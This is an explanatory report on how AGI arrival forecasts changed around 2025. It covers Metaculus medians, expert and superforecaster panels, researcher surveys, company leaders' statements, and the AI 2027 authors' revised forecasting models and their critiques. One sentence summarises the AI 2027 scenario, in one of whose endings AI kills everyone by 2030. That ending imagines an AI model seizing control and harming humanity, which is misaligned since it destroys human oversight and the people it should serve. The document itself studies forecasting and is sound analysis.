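# Whether AGI Timeline Forecasts Partially Reversed in 2025

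## How to read an AGI forecast and recognise a reversal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as human experts. For years, researchers, amateur and professional forecasters, and the heads of AI companies have published estimates of when it will arrive. Between 2020 and 2024, most of these estimates moved earlier, some by decades. In 2025, several prominent ones moved later by a few years, and in 2026 some moved earlier again.

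Whether 2025 counts as a partial reversal depends a good deal on which dates one compares. The definition of AGI above is a working one, but each forecast has its own exact definition, and a date for one kind of system can't stand in for a date for another. Even for a single forecaster and definition, there is more than one date to choose from.

### One forecast, several dates

An AGI forecast is a probability distribution, meaning that the forecaster divides 100% probability among the years in which AGI might arrive, usually leaving some for the distant future. Headlines give one date from this distribution. The modal year, or mode, is the year the forecaster thinks most likely. The median arrival date is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. The mean is the average of all the possible dates, weighted by probability.

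These dates differ because AGI forecasts are lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late. The table shows an invented forecast, dated 2026, with the later years grouped to keep the arithmetic short.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
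| 2033 | 15% | 70% |
| 2040 | 15% | 85% |
| 2060 | 10% | 95% |
| 2100 | 5% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, the median is 2030 and the mean is about 2037. If the forecaster moves the last 5% from 2100 to 2200, the mean moves five years later, while the mode and median stay the same. The mean is a poor summary because it is so sensitive to remote possibilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an extreme example from a survey of AI researchers. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000 years.

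Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. Metaculus is an online platform where volunteers submit probabilities for future events and are scored for accuracy. Early in 2025, the median forecast for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. Forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of arrival before October 2026 and a one-in-four chance after April 2038, so the middle half of the distribution ran from three and a half years before the median to eight years after it. With a spread that wide, a shift of a year or two in the median is a modest change of opinion. The philosopher Toby Ord defends wide spreads in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, arguing that well-informed people have long disagreed about AGI and none of them is in a position to dismiss the rest.

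A forecast can appear to have been revised when one report gives its mode and another gives its median. Suppose the forecaster in the table gives two interviews a few months apart, with the same forecast in both. The first journalist reports the most likely year, 2027, and the second reports the median, 2030. Someone who reads both articles could wrongly conclude that the forecaster now expects AGI three years later.

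Something similar happened with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by then, but the scenario kept its date because 2027 was still his modal year, the one he considered most likely. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the whole team regarded 2027 as the modal year or close to it. Comparing the 2027 in the title with any later median of Kokotajlo's therefore starts a year too early. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that several newspapers made this mistake.

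### The shortening from 2020 to 2024

The Metaculus question on general AI opened in 2020, so its record spans these years. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, to meet the question's definition a single system must show expertise across many fields, have robotic skills good enough to assemble a car from instructions, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. The careers charity 80,000 Hours objects in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the robotics requirement could delay the date well past the point at which AI can do most remote work, and that a system could also meet the definition without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

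In 2020 the Metaculus community's median forecast for AGI was about 50 years away. A plot in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a post from spring 2023, shows the date drifting later during 2021 and then falling steeply. The Decoder put the fall at about 25 years within a year, from mid-2057 to October 2031. *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023) gave the date as 2040 in November 2022 and linked the drop in spring 2022 to a run of AI breakthroughs that came sooner than many expected. The date then hardly moved, and 80,000 Hours reported that it was still 2031 in December 2024. Most of the shortening on Metaculus therefore came in one large drop in 2022 and early 2023. Some of that drop may reflect new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds. On an easier Metaculus question about "weak" general AI, the number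 of participants grew from about 20 to 747 over roughly the same period.

AI researchers' forecasts also moved earlier but remained much later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. For a separate question about every occupation, the 50% date moved from 2164 to 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the gap of about 70 years between the two 2023 dates is hard to explain, and Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the reason.

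The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers asked to name the year in which the all-tasks milestone would be 50% likely put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Timelines shortened between the surveys under either wording, because even 34 years was less than the 37 years of the combined forecast in 2022. The exact date also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski pooled the task and occupation answers from 2023, took medians where Grace and colleagues had averaged, and got a 50% date of 2073. Adamczewski would rather not quote a 50% date, and suggests saying that the researchers thought full automation 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

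Forecasts had also moved later before 2025. The 50% date for automating every occupation went from 2136 in a 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, before dropping to 2116. Researchers in the later surveys also expected 15 of 18 narrower milestones from the 2016 survey to take longer. Very small changes can come from data processing alone. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) note that they first reported the 2022 all-tasks date as 2059, and that cleaner data and minor code changes moved it to 2060. That one-year correction is as large as the entire change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060.

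### Measuring how much of a shortening comes undone

A revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same event by the same forecaster or group. A reversal occurs when revisions that had been running one way turn and run the other way. To say how complete a reversal is, one can calculate the retracement, the share of an earlier shortening that a later lengthening undoes:

retracement = (later date − earliest date) ÷ (starting date − earliest date)

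The starting date is the median when forecasts began to shorten, the earliest date is the lowest the median reached, and the later date is the median after it rose again. A result of 0% means the forecast has stayed at its earliest date, 100% means it has returned to its starting date, and anything in between is a partial reversal.

The retracement percentage depends heavily on the starting year. A forecaster's median might be 2060 in 2020, 2040 in 2022, 2033 in 2023 and 2030 in 2024, then move back to 2033 in 2025. Measured from 2020, the retracement is 3 years out of 30, or 10%. Measured from 2022, it is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Measured from 2023, it is 3 out of 3, a complete reversal. All three figures are correct, so a retracement figure is informative only when its starting year is given. Otherwise, a writer can make the 2025 change look large or small by choosing where to start.

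### Why the direction of a revision should come as a surprise

A rational forecaster cannot take the past fall in AGI dates as a reason to expect their own probabilities to keep shifting towards earlier dates. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% and feels certain that next year's models will persuade them to say 60%. They already believe that the persuasive evidence is coming, so they should say 60% now.

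Under the principle of conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is given what they know now. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

A forecaster may still expect to move one way more often than the other, as long as the sizes of the moves make up for it. Suppose good news for AI progress is 80% likely and would raise the forecaster's probability of AGI by a given date from 50% to 55%. Bad news, which is 20% likely, must then lower it to 30%, because 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50. This forecaster would usually shorten their timeline slightly and occasionally lengthen it sharply, so neither a run of shortenings nor a sudden lengthening is enough to show that someone reasoned badly.

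The principle applies to probabilities and to the mean date, but not to the median, which is the figure most people quote. If 2027 ends without AGI or any other news, the forecaster in the table's invented example removes the 20% on 2027 and scales up the rest. The median then moves from 2030 to 2033, and the forecaster could have said in advance that this was 80% likely. The probability of AGI by 2030 still follows the principle. It had a 20% chance of rising to 100%, if AGI arrived in 2027, and an 80% chance of falling from 55% to about 44%, which average out to 55%. Some lengthening of medians is therefore normal in any year that passes without AGI, though the effect is slight for a forecaster who gave that year little probability.

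The post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* shows the problem with extrapolating forecast revisions. It drew a straight line through the community's past forecasts, which had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year. Extended forward, the line implied that AGI would arrive in October 2025. In the discussion below the post, a second line, drawn only through forecasts made since the start of 2022, fell by 16 years per year and implied arrival at Halloween 2023. Both dates passed, and the question was still open on Metaculus in November 2026. If the community had believed either line in spring 2023, it would have moved its forecast to the predicted date immediately instead of revising it year by year.

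### What forecasters were reacting to

Much of the argument about 2025 concerns reasoning models and the measurement of time horizons. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Developers can often improve such a model's answers by using more computation each time it is run, which researchers call inference scaling.

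A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. At the usual 50% rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take far less time, or more.

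Three competing explanations could account for why forecasts moved later in 2025. Hype may have made earlier forecasts too short for the evidence, and the 2025 changes partly corrected them. The earlier dates may instead have been reasonable at the time, and new evidence during 2025 justified later ones. Or the move may have been a fluctuation within a steady, continuing trend towards shorter timelines.

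## How far crowd forecasts, expert panels and company leaders moved

All five expert groups whose forecasts 80,000 Hours reviewed shortened their AGI timelines in the years before 2025. Showing that a group later lengthened them requires repeated answers to the same question, ideally from the same people, before and during 2025. Few groups have such a record. The Metaculus question on general AI comes closest, because forecasters can update their answers at any time. The large expert surveys are too infrequent, and company leaders tend to give ranges that are hard to compare.

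### Metaculus in 2025 and 2026

Wiblin (2026) says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that forecasts shortened when reasoning models appeared, then lengthened in the second half of 2025 until they were longer than before those models existed. Wiblin's evidence on dates is the Metaculus question, whose median moved out by 28 months, from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026.

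*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about when computers might have minds, also noted the median in June 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy of the question page from February 2026.

| Date of reading | Median for general AI | Middle half of the distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – | Wiblin |
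| By 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| June 2025 | 2033 | – | *Futures with Digital Minds* |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | – | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | – | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | Metaculus |
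| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |

The Metaculus median reached a low point between Wiblin's start and end dates. It had dropped to April 2030 by late February 2025, then rose by 43 months to November 2033. The median was already in 2033 by June, so at least 33 of those 43 months came before August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which some commentators took as a sign that progress had stalled. The Metaculus crowd's timelines therefore began lengthening before the second half of the year, when Wiblin thinks the mood changed.

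Wiblin also claimed that forecasts ended up later than they were before reasoning models. This was true of Metaculus in January 2026, when the median was November 2033. The median had been about two years earlier in both 2023 (October 2031) and late 2024 (January 2032), and it was probably close to those dates when o1 came out in September 2024. The claim would still hold if the median in mid-2024 was a year later than these readings suggest. It no longer held by the second half of 2026, when the median was back to November 2030, about a year earlier than the 2023 and late 2024 medians.

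The size of the 2025 retracement depends on which earlier forecast is the starting point. Starting from January 2032, the median shortened by 21 months and then lengthened by 43, a retracement of just over 200%. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports that in January 2022 the median was 2055. Starting from that forecast, the retracement is about 14%.

The crowd also came to see both the arrival of general AI in 2026 or 2027 and a very long wait for it as less likely. In February 2025 it gave a one-in-four chance that general AI would arrive after April 2038. In the second half of 2026 that date was October 2036, 18 months earlier, even though the median was still seven months later than at its 2025 low.

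Shifts of a few months in the Metaculus median probably mean little. The median was October 2033 in mid-October 2025 and June 2033 about two weeks later, according to the page of a related question by Anthony (2020). The lengthening in early 2025 and the shortening in 2026 were both several times larger than this four-month difference.

### What the Metaculus question requires and who answers it

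The question requires more than cognitive ability, since the system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a car. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the question, the car is a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, and one successful demonstration is enough for both this task and the Turing test. The system must also average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions and score highly on a programming benchmark.

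Someone who became more pessimistic about robotics in 2025 would therefore have moved their Metaculus forecast later, even if their view of office work hadn't changed. Metaculus doesn't collect separate forecasts for the two, so it is unclear how much of the change concerned AGI in the cognitive sense.

New participants can also move a crowd's median even if nobody changes their mind. The question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 by mid-October. If all 300 newcomers ruled out an early arrival, and the community forecast simply pooled everyone's probabilities, the new median would be the date by which the original forecasters saw a 60% chance of arrival, because 60% of 1,500 is half of 1,800. In February 2025 that date lay between April 2030, their 50% date, and April 2038, their 75% date, probably in 2032 or 2033.

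Newcomers could therefore account for most of the lengthening only if nearly all of them were sceptics. That seems unlikely, though a milder imbalance may explain part of it. The later return to earlier dates is harder to explain this way, because the median fell by 27 months between June 2026 and the latest reading while the number of forecasters stayed at about 1,900.

Anthony's question, about "weakly general" AI, has an easier set of tests. The Decoder's examples include solving the maths section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from an image, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must have all the required skills and be able to explain how it works. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026. It had moved to August 2027 by October 2025 and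 to June 2028 by June 2026, then back to September 2027 later in 2026.

Forecasters put weakly general AI, the easier milestone, about two years away at each of the first three readings. Part of the lengthening probably comes from time passing without its arrival, since in December 2024 they gave it a one-in-four chance of arriving by September 2025. The passage of time can't explain much of the change on the harder question, because forecasters had put little probability on arrival between February and October 2025. Over those months, the median went from about five years away to eight.

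### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike Metaculus, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can track the same people from one round to the next. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events).

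The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first time LEAP repeated a question. Panellists estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are a 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is an 8 (of the century), agriculture is a 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans is a 10.

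Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The change was clearer in the answers people thought most likely. The share of experts who put AI on a par with electricity rose from 38% at first to 53% by spring 2026.

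These results are compatible with the lengthening of timelines on Metaculus. LEAP began after most of that lengthening and has no answers to this question from earlier in 2025. The Metaculus median also changed little overall between summer 2025 and spring 2026, moving from 2033 to late 2032 or early 2033. If LEAP panellists became more pessimistic in the autumn and recovered by April, two surveys nine months apart would not show the change. Forecasts of impact are also only indirect evidence about dates, since someone could expect AI to matter more by 2040 without expecting AGI sooner.

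LEAP also asked for an AGI date, but not until 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs. Running the system must cost no more than five times what people would be paid for equivalent work. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They also estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did.

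The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens by then, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Both years leave out the 20% chance that agreement never comes this century, so neither is a median arrival date in the usual sense. The experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (half of 80%). The experts also gave a 75% chance of agreement by 2065, on the same assumption. Combining these figures puts the overall 50% date in the late 2050s, although medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

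The panel's experts also disagree widely with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 LEAP question about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

### AI researchers and safety leaders

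AI Impacts has run four large surveys of published AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and its results did not come out until 2026. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers' forecasts continued to move earlier after 2023.

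These answers date from December 2024, before forecasts on Metaculus lengthened, so they don't show what researchers thought in 2026 or whether they changed their minds in 2025. One of the survey's forecasts already looks far too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize stature until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

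People who work on AI safety expect AGI considerably sooner. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports February 2026 answers from 59 attendees of a conference on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Among those who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

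This survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Because that includes much physical work, one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Several readers of the survey objected that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take up AI safety and be invited to such an event. That makes 2033 a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. It also doesn't show whether the attendees had changed their minds, because there was no earlier round to compare it with.

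It is tempting to make up for missing rounds by joining different surveys together. The next table shows why this doesn't work.

| Group | When asked | What AI must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI safety leaders (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*) | February 2026 | More than 90% of 2025 job roles, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
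| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April to May 2026 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |

If the forecasts are read as a single series, the dates move 14 years earlier between 2023 and February 2026, then 17 years in the other direction within three months. Nothing that happened that spring could justify such a large change. The definition doesn't explain it either, because LEAP left out physical work, which makes its test look easier than the one in the safety leaders' survey. The main difference is who answered, though LEAP's requirement that most of the panel agree may also make its date somewhat later.

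### Company leaders and individual forecasters

The heads of the leading AI companies sounded confident in early 2025. Wiblin quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that January, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" would quite likely exist within two to three years, or by about 2027 or early 2028.

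None of these statements is a median. Altman's gave no date, and "probably" or "quite likely" could mean anything from just over 50% to 80% or more. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported that Altman said OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to a headline on the page of Anthony's question. An AI researcher is a narrower goal than AGI, so the 2028 date doesn't show whether Altman had become more or less optimistic.

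There is better evidence that Amodei's dates moved later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the forecasts of 15 people and groups, most of them individual researchers, at four points between 2023 and April 2026. During 2025, the forecasts of Amodei, Metaculus, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and *AI 2027* co-authors Kokotajlo and Lifland moved later. Only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. The chart includes Hassabis, but FutureSearch reports no move by him. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

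To put so many forecasts on one chart, FutureSearch treated them all as predictions of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledges that this definition doesn't fit some of them well. The Metaculus question, for example, also requires a robot to build a model car. FutureSearch also rounded the dates on which people made their forecasts, so a revision from January 2026 can appear under late 2025. The chart is good evidence of which direction people moved but less reliable on how far, especially for Amodei, whose early statement gave a range with no exact probability.

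Company leaders' predictions have held up fairly well since then. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and judged that the leaders were a little too optimistic, while experts, superforecasters and the public had mostly underestimated progress. As a rule of thumb, what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. His comparison assesses accuracy and doesn't show whether Altman or Hassabis changed their dates during 2025.

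Outside the *AI 2027* team, the evidence that timelines lengthened in 2025 comes mainly from Metaculus and Wildeford, and less certainly from Amodei. That is little evidence for claims about what "experts" came to think that year. AI researchers and safety leaders may also have lengthened their timelines, but nobody asked them the same question before and after the change.

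## How the AI 2027 authors moved their dates, and why

Two of the *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, left an unusually full record of how their AGI forecasts changed, with a median and at least a brief reason for most revisions. By January 2026, each man's median for AGI was about three and a half years later than the earliest median he had given. Much of that change came from faults they found in their own forecasting models, and less came from news about AI.

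### The scenario and what its authors believed

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. He already had a reputation as a forecaster. According to Astral Codex Ten, he wrote a blog post in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, predicting the next five years of AI, and it turned out broadly right. Lifland is a superforecaster who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND.

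*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. In its story, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and the better AI this produces speeds up research further. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by early 2028. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

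The authors expected the scenario's events to take longer. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, three years later than Kokotajlo's. Scott Alexander, the co-author who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw roughly a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

### Both authors' medians from 2018 to January 2026

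By AGI, the authors mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make this testable, they ask whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The AI Futures Project has published this history of both men's medians:

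| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
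| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo gave no median in 2018 or early 2020, so the AI Futures Project inferred one from the chance he gave of human-level AI by 2040 (30%, then 40%). In November 2020 he was forecasting a "point of no return", which may not coincide with AGI. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he shortened his timeline in January 2024 and again that summer, though he thinks GPT-4 and time spent with people who had shorter timelines contributed. The 2025 entries are firmer. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also gives Lifland's median as around 2031 at one point.

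Kokotajlo first pushed his forecast back in February 2025, six months before OpenAI released GPT-5. His main reason was an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, about how far AI would still have to go after doing well on research benchmarks. He thought he was probably receptive to it because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In August he moved his date to the end of 2029 after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose assessment he broadly shared. In November he said "around 2030", because progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. In January 2026, after work on a new forecasting model, he gave December 2030.

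Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He cited corrections to the April models and "downlift", a reference to METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 based on early results from the new model. Using the finished model, he gave January 2035, which may not be a change, since in November he had named only a year.

Neither man mentions GPT-5 among his reasons, although Kokotajlo revised his forecast in August, the month it was released. The same modelling work moved the two forecasters in opposite directions. Early versions of the April models gave shorter timelines than Lifland expected and helped bring his forecast from 2035 to 2031, while the argument behind one of them persuaded Kokotajlo to make his forecast one year later.

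### How much of the earlier shortening they undid

When the AI Futures Project plots these forecasts, it treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so "2027" becomes 2027.5. By this convention, Kokotajlo's median moved 3.45 years later, from 2027.5 to 2030.95, and Lifland's moved 3.5 years later, from 2031.5 to 2035.0. The table shows how much of the earlier shortening these moves reversed, measured from several starting forecasts.

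| Forecaster | Starting forecast | Years of shortening | Years of lengthening | Retracement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2020 (2050.5) | 23 | 3.45 | 15% |
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 (2030.5) | 3 | 3.45 | 115% |
| Lifland | 2021 (2060.5) | 29 | 3.5 | 12% |
| Lifland | January 2024 (2038.5) | 7 | 3.5 | 50% |
| Lifland | Mid-2024 (2035.5) | 4 | 3.5 | 88% |

Kokotajlo's two figures differ so much because 20 of his 23 years of shortening fell between early 2020 and November 2020. The 15% is less reliable because it depends on the inferred median of 2050. The 115% depends on treating each forecast year as the middle of that year. If "2030" and "2027" could each mean any date in the year, the figure could be anywhere from just under 100% to almost 150%. Anywhere in that range, he had undone more or less all the shortening since late 2020.

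Kokotajlo's forecast date for AGI was about the same in January 2026 as it had been five years earlier. He had expected AGI in ten years and now expected it in five, as one would expect if nothing in between had changed his mind overall. Lifland's date was still about 25 years earlier than in 2021, so lengthening his timeline had reversed only a small part of the earlier change.

### The two models of April 2025

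Both models published with *AI 2027* forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, a milestone that comes before AGI. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI that can do any coding task the leading AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

Their simpler model, time-horizon extension, projects METR's time horizons forward. It starts from 15 minutes, the length of task that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time in March 2025. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, though he thought anything from a month to 1,200 years was plausible. Jurkovic guessed six weeks.

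Going from 15 minutes to ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, takes a little over 16 doublings. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every three and a half months from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on four and a half months. At that rate, 16 doublings take about six years, which gives a date of 2031.

They thought it about equally likely that the doublings would get faster, each taking 10% less time than the one before. On this "superexponential" path, the same 16 doublings take about three years, which leads to 2028. The model then moved these dates earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research, and added a few months for making the coder fast and cheap enough. With all of Lifland's central estimates, it gave September 2028 if the doubling time stayed constant and January 2027 if it shrank. Help from AI therefore moved the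 date earlier by roughly a year and a half on the superexponential path and nearly three years on the constant one.

The second model, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR designed. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then how long it would take to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. Lifland allowed 18 months for AI to manage much longer tasks and six months for it to work without ready-made tests of success. He added about seven months for speed and cost, five and a half for unforeseen obstacles, and six in total for large codebases, interacting projects and specialised skills. The gaps add up to about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress. The model again shortened this total to allow for help from AI.

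Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also took part. The table shows everyone's median year for a superhuman coder.

| Basis of forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Time-horizon extension, revised May 2025 | 2029 | – | – |
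| Benchmarks and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 | – | – |

FutureSearch's central estimates for the gaps add up to more than six years, because its forecasters expected more trouble with large codebases, missing feedback and unforeseen obstacles. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* argues that even on a single well-defined project, a team of AI agents has to choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results.

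Lifland's own forecast was also two or three years later than his models' results, because he suspected that the models contained mistakes or left things out. He added one more year to get from a superhuman coder to AGI, which brought his AGI forecast to 2031.

### What titotal found wrong with them

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of both models, based partly on reading the code. One objection was that the superexponential curve makes the time horizon infinite before the end of 2028, even if it starts at a nanosecond. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Yet Lifland and Jurkovic gave this curve a 40% to 45% probability and treated the 10% figure as certain.

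METR's data could not show whether the curve was right. Titotal fitted two different curves to the data about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months by then.

Much therefore depends on whether each increase in the length of task an AI can do comes more easily than the last. Lifland found it plausible that an AI able to do 100-year tasks would need few new skills for 1,000-year ones, even if going from one day to ten days was hard. Titotal thought increases were more likely to get harder for language models, since they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long projects. Lifland's May revision allowed for uncertainty about the 10%, and in many simulations the speed-up started only at longer horizons, but Titotal saw no better evidence for this version than for the original.

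Titotal also found that the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates and that adjusting a fitted curve by judgement was reasonable, but he agreed that the write-up should have made this clear.

Another objection was to the formula for how much AI speeds up research. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that AI progress was well over 50% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

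That part of the code did contain a mistake, which Lifland and Jurkovic described in a note added in December 2025. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists, the intended formula gives a speed of 1.87 halfway there, but the code gave 3.06. The mistake made the model's median about nine months too early. Correcting it also removes the oddity titotal had noticed, because the intended formula never gives a speed below 1, however far back one runs it.

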